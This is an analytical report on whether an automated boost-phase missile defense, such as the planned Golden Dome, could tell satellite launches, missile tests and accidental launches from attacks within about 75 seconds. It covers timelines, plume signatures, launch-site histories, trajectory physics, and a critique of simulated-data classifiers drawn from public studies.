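# Misidentifying Space Launches, Missile Tests and Accidental Launches in Automated Boost-Phase Missile Defense

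## The firing decision in boost phase and the launches that can be mistaken for an attack

Boost-phase missile defense is meant to destroy a long-range missile in the first minutes of its flight, while its engines are still burning. The usual target is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket with a range of more than 5,500 km that climbs under power for a few minutes and then coasts through space. The United States explored orbiting weapons for this purpose under President Reagan in the 1980s and gave them up. It is now paying twelve companies to develop them for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025.

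A boost-phase interceptor has to launch about a minute after the missile does. By then, sensors have shown that a large rocket is climbing and roughly which way it is heading, but they may not have shown whether it carries a nuclear warhead, a test payload or a weather satellite.

### Why defenders want to shoot early

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study of possible US defenses against North Korea, divides an ICBM's flight into three phases. The boost phase lasts three to five minutes for current missiles. The midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts above the atmosphere, takes another 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase, from re-entry to impact, takes less than a minute.

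Midcourse gives the defender the most time, but it is also when the target is hardest to identify. Outside the atmosphere, a lightweight decoy can be very hard to tell from a real warhead, and one missile can release many decoys. During boost, the defender sees a single object with a bright exhaust plume, and an early enough hit stops the missile before it releases anything. In principle, one good boost-phase system could also protect a very large area, since it would not matter which city the missile was heading for.

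To reach the missile in time, an interceptor on land or at sea has to be within roughly 400 to 1,000 km of the point where they will meet, and a North Korean ICBM bound for the United States would in most cases be over China by then. Interceptors in orbit avoid that problem. A space-based interceptor is a small rocket that waits on a satellite a few hundred kilometers up, leaves orbit on command and releases a kill vehicle, a homing final stage that steers itself into the rising missile. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) calculated in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* that at the expected closing speeds of 10 km/s or more, the collision would release as much energy as ten times the kill vehicle's mass in TNT, so it needs no explosive. But the satellites keep moving and the Earth turns beneath them, so only a few interceptors are within reach of any launch site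 at a given moment, and proposals therefore call for thousands.

### The launches a defense may have to judge

An attack is ordinarily the launch of a live warhead against a target on a government's orders. The missile need not follow the usual arc. A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) puts its weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full orbit, so its first minutes are effectively the same as those of a satellite launch.

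A space launch vehicle, the rocket that puts a satellite into orbit, can use much the same hardware as a missile. In April 2020, Iran orbited a satellite with a three-stage rocket called the Qased, which the American Physical Society thinks Iran could probably turn into a long-range missile.

Missile tests resemble an attack even more closely than space launches do, because the rocket is a missile. Only the payload and destination differ, since the testing country flies a dummy or instrumented payload toward an impact area it has chosen. It may announce the test beforehand through a launch notice, a message to another government or a published warning to aircraft and ships, or it may give no notice. Announced and unannounced tests look identical from orbit at ignition.

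Two other kinds of launch involve a missile that may well be armed. An accidental launch happens without an order, through technical or human error. An unauthorized launch is ordered by someone who lacks the authority to do so. Infrared sensors detect only heat and motion and cannot show who ordered a launch, so both kinds would look like a very small attack. American policy long held that a defense should stop them. According to the American Physical Society, the National Missile Defense Act of 1999 restricted the country to defending against a limited attack, a term that covered the accidental or unauthorized launch of one or a few ICBMs by Russia or China.

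A firing rule has to treat these cases differently. Shooting at a satellite launch or a missile test is a mistake because the rocket is not attacking anyone. An armed missile launched by accident may still destroy a city, so a defender might have good reason to shoot at it even knowing that no one meant to attack. Some false targets are not large rockets. Jet aircraft and bright fires on the ground produce hot spots in infrared images, and an adversary could fire decoy rockets to draw interceptors away from the real missile.

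*Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), from an earlier study co-chaired by Kleppner and Lamb and first released in 2003, concluded that in many cases the defense could not distinguish a peaceful space launch from an attack, because ICBMs and space launchers can have similar flight profiles. In those cases, the defense "would have to shoot at every rocket" that nobody had cleared as harmless before launch. The group did not estimate what share of launches this would involve. It also left command, control and battle management outside its study, so its conclusion is a judgment about the physics of early flight and does not describe any actual procedure.

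### One launch, second by second

A hypothetical launch of North Korea's Hwasong-18 at Boston illustrates the physics of that judgment. The Hwasong-18 is a solid-fuel ICBM whose engines burn for about 170 seconds.

Under the American Physical Society's assumptions, the defense has no confirmed detection for the first half minute. The American satellites in service when Kleppner and colleagues wrote were inadequate for this job because they could not detect a plume below an altitude of 10 km and sampled it only once every ten seconds. The physicists therefore modeled a system that looks down to the ground and scans once a second. Dense cloud can still hide the rocket from that sensor, so they assumed it would first detect a bright spot at 7 km. The computers then have to distinguish the spot from aircraft and fires by its high horizontal speed, and track it long enough to determine its heading.

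This process produces a firing solution, a track good enough to send an interceptor in roughly the right direction. It is available about 45 seconds after launch for a solid-fuel missile and about 65 seconds after launch for a liquid-fuel one, which accelerates more slowly. Kleppner and colleagues note that the "threatening rocket" in this calculation could equally be a peaceful space launch. A firing solution also does not identify the missile's target, because paths from North Korea to the lower 48 states span about 40 degrees and a missile can change course partway up.

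The last useful moment to hit a missile comes before its engines stop, because it can reach most targets without its full burn. In the American Physical Society's model, an interceptor has to strike the Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds of launch to protect Boston. Waiting for burnout to learn more would gain almost nothing, since a missile might release its payload less than a second after its thrust ends.

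The interceptor has 100 seconds to fly if it launches at the first opportunity. The American Physical Society describes firing at that point as in effect "almost automatic" because there is no decision time, meaning "any additional time after the ICBM's trajectory is first estimated". The defense can use decision time to judge whether it has detected "an ICBM, a different type of missile, or a spoof", resolve doubts about how its own system is performing, and refine its estimate of the missile's type, capability and path. Barton and colleagues also include the time that parts of the system need to communicate with each other, so thirty seconds of decision time leaves much less than thirty seconds for deliberation.

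In his talk *The "Golden Dome"*, Frederick Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the 2025 study, estimated that a system would usually need "30 seconds or more" beyond the first 45 to determine that the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory. If this takes 30 seconds, the interceptor launches at 75 seconds and has 70 seconds left to reach its target. The table compares the Hwasong-18 with the Hwasong-15, an older liquid-fuel missile.

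| Seconds after launch (approximate) | Hwasong-18, solid fuel | Hwasong-15, liquid fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 30 | 45 |
| Firing solution available | 45 | 65 |
| Firing after 30 s of decision time | 75 | 95 |
| Latest intercept that protects Boston | 145 | 260 |
| Engines burn out | 170 | 289 |
| **Flight time left, firing at once** | **100** | **195** |
| **Flight time left, after 30 s of decision time** | **70** | **165** |

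Liquid-fuel missiles leave more time for a decision. A 30-second pause takes up about a sixth of the interceptor's flying time against the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, but nearly a third against the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. The threat is also moving toward solid fuel. North Korea has already deployed the Hwasong-18, and Lamb gives 170 seconds as a typical boost phase for solid-fuel ICBMs. He calculates that an ICBM launched from the nearest Russian missile base could reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. A country that wanted to defeat such a defense could also build missiles with a shorter burn.

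All these numbers come from models, and the modelers chose several assumptions that favor the defense, such as modern sensors that work as intended. A defender can gain some time by intercepting later. The American Physical Society, in its estimates for interceptors in orbit, allowed intercepts of the Hwasong-18 as late as 165 seconds, which left Alaska and the northern cities undefended. A defender can also gain decision time by adding interceptors, but a 30-second pause raises the minimum constellation against one Hwasong-18 from 1,600 interceptors to 3,600. The panel also says that better sensors and machine learning might speed up both the trajectory estimate and the decision to fire, but that no one has yet quantified by how much. Faster software would shorten the computation, but the defender would still have to wait for the rocket to clear the clouds and for an orbital launch and an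 attack to begin following visibly different paths.

### Where Golden Dome stands in late 2026

The United States has never put interceptors in orbit, and the program is still testing competing prototypes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge, announced in August that 12 contractors had passed the first of four planned milestones, ground tests in which they moved data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrated propulsion. For the second, the contractors must launch interceptors to a designated location in space in flight tests that begin in 2027. Larger production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judges a full constellation feasible.

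The official timetable is quick. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), a Pentagon official said the goal is a first operational capability in summer 2028 and the finished system in 2035. The 2028 goal covers the whole shield, which will then rely mainly on existing weapons. The administration wants an integrated demonstration of the orbital part by 2028. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, told Scientific American for *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that she expects a test "just to be able to say we checked that box." Congress has not yet settled the program's 2027 funding.

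The command-and-control software is further along than the interceptors. The first large tests of Golden Dome were meant to validate that software and the links between sensors and weapons, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). By November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, was saying that the software had "passed with flying colors," but the program has released few specifics, and it is not public whether any of the tests included a satellite launch or a foreign missile test that the software was supposed to leave alone. The 2027 flights, as described, will not show whether the software can tell such launches from an attack either, because the interceptor will be aimed at a chosen point in space and there will be no rocket to identify.

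China may have tested a space-based interceptor in late October 2026. Three people familiar with the test told Reuters that the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). It is not known whether the projectile hit. The tracking company LeoLabs said it lacked the evidence to link the satellite's movements to the alleged test, as Novelly (2026) reports in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*. However, independent observers found that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test on October 31, according to Trevithick (2026) in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*. That missile was launched from the Taiyuan Space Center, so a missile test can begin at a site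 whose name suggests satellite launches. If the reports are right, China was shooting at its own missile and knew beforehand what it was, an advantage an operational Chinese system would not have with American launches.

In September, Guetlein said that Golden Dome would first address "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland." Either attack could be hard to distinguish from a test or satellite launch, because it could involve few missiles and come without a preceding crisis. A decapitation attack, which is a surprise strike on a country's leaders, adds further pressure because it targets the people who would otherwise give the order to fire.

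### Authority to fire before the launch

In 2003 Lamb told APS News, in *APS Study Questions Feasibility of Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, that even the most optimistic scenarios left "no time for human decisions" and that any system would have to be fully automated. That is too strong if taken literally, at least on the later figures. The 2025 study finds some decision time against a liquid-fuel missile heading for Los Angeles, and a large enough constellation could provide 30 seconds against a solid-fuel one. An officer at a console could check a display in 30 seconds, but that is hardly enough time to find a president, explain the situation and wait for an answer.

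According to a National Academies report, such short timelines require the commander on the spot to already hold authority from the national leadership to launch an interceptor immediately after sensors detect a threat missile. Under this arrangement, called pre-authorized engagement, the leadership approves the conditions for firing in advance and makes no new decision about the particular launch. Either a duty officer or software alone could apply those conditions. In both cases, people will have made the important judgment weeks or years earlier, when they could not observe the rocket.

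The term "threat missile" obscures the difficulty, because at 45 seconds the defense knows a rocket's heading but not yet whether it is a threat. Lamb warns that heavy automation and so little time would raise the risk of firing by mistake. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a rule strict enough to spare every satellite launch may let a real attack through. The question is whether anyone can write a standing order under which the defense would fire on an attack and reliably leave other countries' satellite launches and tests alone, using only evidence available within about 75 seconds of ignition.

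## What launch site, booster type and exhaust plume reveal

A boost-phase defense cannot detect a rocket rising through thick cloud for the first 30 to 45 seconds. After that, it detects a point of infrared light. The light's position, brightness and wavelengths, and how it changes when the rocket drops its first stage, can help identify the rocket. American warning crews already use such evidence to tell satellite launches from missiles, but this takes them minutes, and an interceptor may have to launch within 75 seconds of the rocket's ignition.

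### Telling a rocket from clouds, fires and aircraft

Rocket exhaust contains hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at wavelengths of about 2.5 to 3 and 4 to 5 micrometers. Cool water vapor in the lower atmosphere absorbs part of the first band. The designers of the Defense Support Program (DSP), the American warning satellites that entered service in 1970, tuned the sensors to the absorbed wavelengths so that moist air would block most of the light from fires and sunlit ground. The moist air also blocks the light from rockets, so DSP cannot detect them below 10 km.

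A newer sensor can use wavelengths that pass through the air, such as 2.2 to 2.4 micrometers, and see to the ground on a clear day, but fires and bright terrain then become visible again. Barton and colleagues assumed that engineers could solve that problem, which left cloud as the main obstacle. Cloud tops over land average 4.7 km and dense cloud is rare above 7 km, so they based their model's detection height on these figures.

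Thin, high cloud lets the plume through but scatters sunlight, and from orbit the scattered light can resemble a rocket. In summer, such clouds are present above 10 km over northeast Asia 20 to 30 percent of the time. Barton and colleagues cite a model of a difficult cloud scene in which about one in 10,000 pixels, each 1.8 km across, would be brighter than a small rocket early in flight. At that rate, a million square kilometers of cloud would produce about 30 false rockets in every scan. Raising the detection threshold by a third cuts that number a hundredfold. A defender can do this and still detect large missiles, because an ICBM's plume can peak at more than 100 times the original threshold.

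Checking the object's movement removes most of the remaining false alarms. In the same study, the model solid-fuel ICBM covers about 13 km of ground in the 15 seconds after detection, or nearly 900 meters per second, which is too fast for a fire, a cloud or almost any aircraft. The liquid-fuel model averages only about 400 meters per second over its first 20 seconds in view. Some fighter jets can match that, so the software would also need to check that the object is as bright as a large rocket and still accelerating. This is probably the most dependable step in the identification, but satellite launchers, test missiles and attacking missiles all pass it.

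### Launch sites and their histories

Once the software has a track, it can extend it backward to estimate the launch point. In clear weather, a sensor that looks down to the ground might detect ignition. Under cloud, the solid-fuel missile is already 7 km downrange when it first appears. With pixels about 1 km across, the estimate should still be good enough to identify the base, though perhaps not the individual pad or silo.

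A launch site's history can be strong evidence of what is being launched. A rocket rising from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana is almost certainly carrying a satellite, because no country tests long-range missiles there. One rising from a field of missile silos is probably a missile. Wright and Fetter (2026) explain in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* that the United States recognizes satellite launches by a known space center, a known space launch vehicle, a familiar ascent and a published launch notice. In their timeline for a nuclear alert, satellites detect the plume within the first minute. Analysts work out the launch location, booster type and ascent profile between the first and fourth minutes, and at four minutes the warning teams must report whether their confidence in a threat is nil, medium or high. A solid-fuel ICBM that burns for 170 seconds would have finished its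 boost phase more than a minute before that report.

Several important sites have been used for both satellite launches and missile tests. Russia launches satellites and test-fires ICBMs from Plesetsk, in the country's northwest. The United States does both at Vandenberg in California, where it regularly tests the Minuteman III. Taiyuan in China, the reported launch site of the missile in the October 2026 interceptor test, is another. At these sites, location alone doesn't show whether a rocket is a satellite launcher or a missile. A more precise estimate of the launch point might help if the missile silos and satellite pads are far enough apart, but getting one depends on the weather.

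Mobile launchers and submarines have no fixed site to compare with past launches. A launch from an unfamiliar patch of forest or ocean is some evidence of a missile, since most satellites are launched from established centers. It is not conclusive, because China launches satellites from platforms at sea, and in 1998 a Russian submarine used a converted missile to put two small satellites into orbit. An unfamiliar location also does not distinguish an attack from a test, since North Korea tests its Hwasong-18 from a mobile launcher, as it would fire it in a war.

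An attacker can also exploit a site's peaceful record. Wright and Fetter describe how a country could put a FOBS weapon on its usual satellite rocket, launch it from its usual space center and send it into an orbit it had used before. They judge that without intelligence about the plan, there is "a good chance" that the United States would classify the weapon as a satellite and ignore it. The disguise works for only a small attack, because several large launches from one center in quick succession would raise suspicion. But a small attack may be enough for a decapitation strike, which they estimate would need as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures. Such a strike is one of the two attacks that Golden Dome is supposed to address first.

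### Satellite launchers built from missiles

A confident match with SpaceX's Falcon 9 points strongly to a space launch, because nobody deploys that booster as a missile. But governments have converted some missiles into space launch rockets, and even a perfect match with one of these doesn't show whether the launch is a space launch or a missile.

In 2007, an American satellite launch and an American missile flight used the same types of motor for roughly the first two minutes. *Satellite Gathers Information In Tracking Missile Launch* (Satellite Today, 2007) reports that the United States launched a modified Minuteman II from Vandenberg so that a research satellite, NFIRE, could record its plume. NFIRE had gone into orbit from Wallops Island, Virginia, four months earlier on a Minotaur I, whose first two stages also come from the Minuteman II.

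The Minotaur family is still in use. In April 2025 a Minotaur IV, which uses motors from the retired Peacekeeper ICBM, carried American intelligence satellites into orbit from Vandenberg. Russia's best-known converted missiles have not flown as recently. The Dnepr, based on the heavy SS-18 missile, last flew in 2015 and sometimes launched from a silo at a working missile base. The original Rokot, based on the SS-19, flew until 2019.

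A missile may be able to reach orbit without conversion if it carries a lighter payload. Wright and Fetter calculate that a Minuteman III that can carry 900 kg over 10,000 km could put about 510 kg into a circular orbit at 120 km. The Soviet Union similarly based its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), which it declared operational in 1968, on the R-36 ICBM. Identifying a booster as a known ICBM therefore does not rule out a satellite or an orbital weapon as its payload.

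### Brightness, spectrum and staging

A plume's apparent brightness depends largely on thrust. In *How Small of a Rocket Signature can GOES "see"?*, Schmit looked for a July 2024 Firefly satellite launch from Vandenberg in images from an American weather satellite. Firefly's rocket has about a tenth of the thrust of a Falcon 9, and Schmit found no plume in any of the satellite's 16 bands at their normal settings, only after stretching the contrast in one of them. A weather satellite is very different from a missile-warning sensor, but the relation between thrust and brightness holds for both. Brightness might help distinguish a launcher as powerful as the Falcon 9 from a missile, but it helps much less with small launchers, since Firefly's rocket has roughly the thrust of a Minuteman III's first stage.

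The change in a plume's brightness over time contains more information than any single reading. Low in the atmosphere, unburned gases in the exhaust mix with oxygen and keep burning behind the rocket, and an ICBM's plume is brightest at an altitude of about 30 km. This afterburning then falls sharply as the air thins and the exhaust slows relative to it. *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense* (Wilkening, 2004) puts the resulting drop in brightness at a factor of 100 to 1,000. The plume regains some brightness higher up. The brightness curve also has a break where the first stage burns out and a smaller second stage takes over. The altitude, depth and timing of these changes depend on the rocket, so an analyst with a complete curve could compare it with recordings of known types.

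The defender must fire before it has a complete curve. The table compares the timing of events in Barton and colleagues' model missiles with the moment of firing after 30 seconds of decision time.

| Seconds after launch (approximate) | Solid-fuel ICBM | Liquid-fuel ICBM |
|---|---|---|
| First stage burns out | 60–65 | 120 |
| **Interceptor fires after 30 s of decision time** | **75** | **95** |
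| Plume enters its dim period | 80 | 115 |
| Plume brightens again | 95 | 135 |

Thirty seconds of decision time is just enough to observe the first staging of the solid-fuel missile. That would help, because a rocket that drops its first stage after about a minute is unlikely to be a large liquid-fuel satellite launcher, though it could still be a solid-fuel launcher such as the Minotaur. The liquid-fuel missile would not stage in that time, and the defender would have to wait 25 seconds past the planned firing time to see its first stage burn out. Liquid-fuel missiles are also the most likely to be confused with ordinary satellite launches, because most large space launchers burn liquid fuel.

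Some of the clearest signs of a satellite launch appear later still. CIMSS's *Satellite signatures of the GOES-U launch, from both GOES-16 and GOES-18* describes the 2024 launch of a weather satellite on a Falcon Heavy. Instruments in orbit recorded the rocket's two side boosters firing their engines to fly back, which no ICBM's boosters do, while the second stage ignited farther downrange. But the image came about three minutes after liftoff, by which time a solid-fuel ICBM would have burned out.

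A spectrum is, in principle, available sooner. Rockets that burn kerosene produce soot, and many solid-fuel motors emit particles of aluminum oxide. Both add a smooth glow across the wavelengths between the sharp peaks from water and carbon dioxide. A spectrum that clearly indicated kerosene and liquid oxygen would favor a satellite launch, since modern ICBMs use propellants that can be stored in the missile for years. A solid-fuel spectrum would favor a missile, though the Minotaur is again an exception. A sensor has to compare several wavelength bands to detect these differences, and the air and cloud between it and the rocket alter the light it receives.

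Wilkening doubts that such evidence would be good enough in time. He examined interceptors fired from aircraft and found that satellite tracking would allow them to be launched about 40 to 70 seconds after the missile. He concluded that identifying the booster at that point would be "very difficult" because staging would not yet have happened, rough tracks would give a poor estimate of acceleration, and the plume might not reliably distinguish liquid from solid fuel. The defender might therefore be unable to tell an ICBM from a medium-range missile that could not reach the United States. Sensors have improved in the more than twenty years since his analysis, but a defender launching this early would still have to decide before staging could help identify the booster.

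### Rockets with no recorded signature

To match a plume against known missile types, a defender needs recordings of those types. In 2004 Barton and colleagues knew of extensive data on American rockets but no comparable database for the countries that worried the United States, none of which had yet tested an ICBM. They warned against guessing foreign signatures from American ones, although they thought early designs such as the Titan might be a useful guide if another country built its liquid-fuel missiles similarly.

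North Korea has since flown several kinds of ICBM, and American satellites have presumably recorded the flights. The United States also has a center dedicated to characterizing missile plumes at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee. It has done this work for decades, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Expands Missile Signature Characterization Capabilities*. What its archive contains on any particular foreign missile is not public.

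Even a very good archive has no entry for a rocket on its first flight, whether it is a new ICBM or a new commercial satellite rocket. A defense system would risk shooting down the commercial rocket if it treated "no match" as hostile, and would let the new missile through if it treated "no match" as harmless.

### What is public about American warning satellites

The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which the United States built to succeed DSP, attempts to identify missiles. According to a brochure carried by Spaceflight Now, its ground software produces launch reports that give the missile type, the launch point and time, the direction of flight and the predicted impact point. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, also says the satellites identify a missile's type, burnout velocity, trajectory and likely target area.

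These descriptions show what the system can eventually report, but not what it can report by 75 seconds. Burnout velocity, for example, is the missile's speed when its engines stop, so nobody can measure it while a boost-phase intercept is still possible. CSIS also reports that SBIRS images the whole Earth every ten seconds. At that rate, a defender would get only four or five images between first detecting a solid-fuel missile at 30 seconds and firing at 75. The satellites also carry a staring sensor that operators can point at areas of interest. It may help considerably, but its performance against a particular launch is not public.

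There are no public figures for how often SBIRS misidentifies a missile's type or how long it takes to identify one correctly. Barton and colleagues could not find the system's expected performance in the open literature, so they modeled a hypothetical satellite. An Air Force Space Command fact sheet listed even the number of satellites and the altitude of the system's elliptical orbits as classified. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that American satellites identify boosters much faster than the open studies suggest. Congress or an allied government would need the classified test results to check whether they do.

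Past American plans for boost-phase weapons assumed this ability. The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a ground-based system that the Pentagon canceled in 2009, had no ground sensors of its own. According to the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), satellites were to report a launch directly to the firing unit, whose computers would evaluate and classify the threat and launch an interceptor.

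The United States is more cautious about relying on infrared for nuclear warning. Wright and Fetter note that it has long required ground-based radar to confirm a satellite warning before it has high confidence that an attack is under way. In their timeline for an ICBM, the radar detects the warheads about ten minutes after launch, which is too late for a boost-phase defense. A radar close to the launch site could contribute earlier, and Wilkening argues that combining radar with infrared would eliminate some false alarms and make decoy rockets harder to build. But the radar would still observe only the outside of the rocket, not the payload.

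### Machine learning on boosters and plumes

Software might extract more from a short observation than an analyst can. Dichter's *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* tested this in 2021, using the altitude and speed shown each second in public webcasts of 122 launches by three manufacturers. The program compared a fragment of one flight with all the others, stretching or compressing time so that similar flights would match even if one ran slightly faster. It then predicted the rocket family by a vote among the three closest matches, with extra weight for rare classes.

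The best version of Dichter's program misidentified the booster family about 12 percent of the time. More data improved its accuracy. For one manufacturer, the share of correct answers rose from 71 percent with a single observation to 87 percent with 30 seconds of observations. The program also classified flights by destination, and it almost always identified the suborbital ones.

That last result is less relevant to missile defense than it sounds. The database held only nine suborbital flights, and all of its launches came from companies that broadcast them, so it offers no evidence about an ICBM on a test or an attack. The fragments began anywhere from 30 to 300 seconds into the flight, so many started after a boost-phase interceptor would have had to launch. The companies also supplied the altitude and speed, whereas a defender would have to estimate both from a moving point of light.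 Dichter attributes many of the errors to sparse data, since the database held no flights similar to the unusual ones.

Research on the plume itself has relied on simulation. In *Research on infrared point target recognition method based on space-based early warning* (2024), Ouyang, Shi and colleagues developed a method for distinguishing rocket exhausts of different temperatures when each appears as a single point. They reported that it worked on images that commercial software generated to imitate those from a high-orbit warning satellite. In *Infrared dynamic scene generation of rocket plume observed by satellite* (2020), Liu, Liu and colleagues simulated the kind of scenes that such methods need. They calculated a rocket's boost trajectory and its plume's radiation, then placed the plume over a background based on data from an Earth-observing instrument.

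Simulation can supply thousands of launches, including missiles that no outsider has recorded, but a classifier may learn the differences that programmers built into the simulation. If real plumes vary more than simulated ones, or if two real rockets resemble each other more closely than their simulated versions do, the classifier's laboratory accuracy will overstate its accuracy on real launches. The much more capable AI models released since these studies may well make better use of a few seconds of light. To show this, a developer would have to test them on real recordings of satellite launches and missile tests, cut off at the moment when the interceptor has to fire.

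## Telling orbit, test range and attack apart by trajectory

Sensors may not be able to identify a rocket from its exhaust within 75 seconds, but they also produce a track, a series of positions from which software can calculate speed, direction and acceleration. A satellite launch's track is clearly different from a missile's by the end of powered flight, but the difference is much smaller when an interceptor has to launch. Missile tests are even harder to recognize, because a test's path may differ from an attack's only in where it ends.

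### Orbital and ballistic flight

A satellite stays in orbit because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. At an altitude of 200 km this takes about 7.8 km/s, and the launcher must release the satellite moving almost exactly horizontally. A missile's payload has to come down, so the missile gives it less speed and aims it upward. To reach a target 10,000 km away with the least energy, a missile that burns out at 200 km needs about 6.9 km/s, directed about 22 degrees above the horizontal. At that speed, a warhead on a much flatter path would come down too soon, and one on a much steeper path would use too much of its speed to gain height.

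Such a missile burns out about three minutes after launch, according to Wright's *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). Its final speed is only 0.9 km/s short of orbital speed, and a missile's last stage could add that much in about 15 seconds. Satellite launchers still burn for much longer, because they accelerate more gently to protect their payloads. The table compares two model missiles from Barton and colleagues with two simulated flights from López García's *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles* (2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano.

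| Rocket | Engines burn for | Final speed | Final angle above horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, solid-fuel ICBM (López García) | 184 s | 6.8 km/s | 15° |
| Solid-fuel ICBM (Barton and colleagues) | 170 s | 7.2 km/s | 19° |
| Liquid-fuel ICBM (Barton and colleagues) | 240 s | 7.3 km/s | 11.5° |
| Soyuz, liquid-fuel satellite launcher (López García) | about 550 s | 7.8 km/s | 0° |

Missiles and space launchers begin their flights in much the same way. Both climb almost straight up for 5 to 20 seconds, tip over slightly, and then let gravity bend their path toward the horizontal as they gain speed. They make large changes of direction later, when the air is too thin to overload or overheat them. The solid-fuel ICBM modeled by Barton and colleagues reaches that point about 102 seconds after launch, when it drops the shroud that protects its warhead. A defender who fires at 75 seconds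 therefore acts before the rocket has done most of the steering that puts it into orbit or sends it toward a city.

### A classifier trained on simulated launches

López García's thesis, researched at the technology company GMV, tested how soon software could tell such rockets apart. It used about 22,500 simulated launches: roughly 7,000 of ballistic missiles with ranges from 1,000 to 13,000 km; 8,500 of anti-satellite missiles, which climb steeply to hit a satellite; and 7,000 of satellite launchers.

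The program compares an unknown rocket with simulated ones at the same altitude rather than at the same time after launch, because a defender who first detects a rocket well above the ground may not know exactly when it took off. At each altitude, the program finds the 25 simulated rockets whose speed and angle of climb are most similar to those of the unknown one. It then assigns the rocket the most common class among these 25, giving closer matches more weight. This method is called K-nearest neighbors, and using 5 or 55 neighbors instead of 25 made little difference. To measure accuracy, López García drew 1,000 launches at random from a part of the database set aside for testing and compared the program's answers with the true classes.

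Using only speed and angle, the program did well at low altitude, became less accurate as the rockets approached 100 km, and then improved again. The three classes are well separated at first, overlap at middle altitudes and separate again higher up. The most common error was labeling a ballistic missile as a satellite launcher, which could let an attack through in a real defense.

Adding acceleration as a third feature improved accuracy at every altitude because it distinguished rockets that were flying at a similar speed and angle but gaining speed at different rates. Combining the probabilities from successive altitudes also helped, since clear evidence from early in the flight could outweigh the confusion near 100 km. With both changes, the program classified every test launch correctly at several altitudes. The remaining errors were all between ballistic and anti-satellite missiles,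 so no satellite launcher was misclassified.

Those results assumed perfect measurements. López García then simulated six infrared satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up. Each satellite measures only the direction to a rocket, so locating the rocket takes at least two. The thesis gives typical direction errors of 15 to 60 microradians. At that distance, even 15 microradians shifts the rocket's apparent position by about half a kilometer. Speed calculated from two positions one second apart could be wrong by several hundred meters per second, and the error in acceleration would be worse.

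With these errors included, accuracy fell most at low altitude, where the program had few measurements. Accuracy recovered as the rockets climbed, and using the whole track again worked better than using a single moment. López García concludes that the program is unreliable below a minimum altitude.

For a boost-phase defense, the classifier has to be accurate at the altitude the rocket has reached when the interceptor must launch. The air pressure at which Barton and colleagues' solid-fuel ICBM drops its shroud implies an altitude of about 90 km at 102 seconds, so the missile is probably around 50 km up at 75 seconds. At that height, the simplest version of the classifier is already losing accuracy even with perfect data, and its accuracy is lowest near 100 km. With noisy data, the program has had only about 40 seconds of track to work with. Accuracy improves above 100 km, but the missile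 would get there roughly half a minute after the interceptor had left.

The defender could keep classifying the rocket during that half minute and beyond. Kleppner and colleagues assumed that interceptors would receive almost continuous tracking updates in flight, so the defender should be able to order one to miss if the target turned out to be a satellite launcher. The defender would lose the interceptor but spare the satellite. This would work only if the evidence became clear before the collision, and an interceptor has to hit a Hwasong-18 heading for Boston within 145 seconds of the missile's launch.

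### How far the simulated results carry over

Every missile in López García's database burns solid fuel, and every satellite launcher burns liquid fuel. The simulated missiles can accelerate at up to 20 g, the launchers at no more than 4 to 4.5 g. The program may therefore have learned to distinguish solid-fuel rockets from liquid-fuel ones rather than missiles from launchers. Outside the database, some missiles burn liquid fuel, such as the Hwasong-15, and some launchers burn solid fuel, such as the Minotaurs.

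The thrust-to-weight ratios of individual rockets suggest that this matters a great deal. At liftoff, the ratio is about 2.5 for López García's Minuteman III and about 1.4 for the Soyuz. The liquid-fuel ICBM in Barton and colleagues' study, loosely based on China's DF-5, has a ratio of about 1.6, so it starts its climb much more like the Soyuz than the Minuteman. Its first stage burns for 120 seconds, almost exactly as long as the Soyuz's boosters. The missile becomes distinctive when its second stage reaches 12 g, but this happens shortly before burnout at 240 seconds, long after the interceptor has to launch.

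The database is also less varied than its size suggests. It contains only three satellite launchers, the Falcon 9, the Soyuz 2.1a and the Long March 7, and all its ICBMs are variations on the Minuteman III. López García produced many of the missile trajectories by launching the same missile in every compass direction, but direction has little effect on a missile's speed, angle or acceleration at a given altitude. Many of the launches used to test the program would therefore have been easy to classify, because the launches it compared them with included near-copies.

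The test launches came from the same simulator as the rest, so they followed the same flight rules. Simulated ICBMs climb vertically for 5 seconds and launchers for 10 to 20. The sample Minuteman takes off at a slight tilt, while the Soyuz goes straight up. These modeling choices could explain some of the clear separation at low altitude, and designers of a real missile could choose differently. López García did check the simulator against published figures for several missiles and launchers, and recommends adding real launcher trajectories to the database.

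The sensor assumptions are also optimistic. The simulated sensors supply a position ten times a second, ten times the scan rate that Barton and colleagues assumed.

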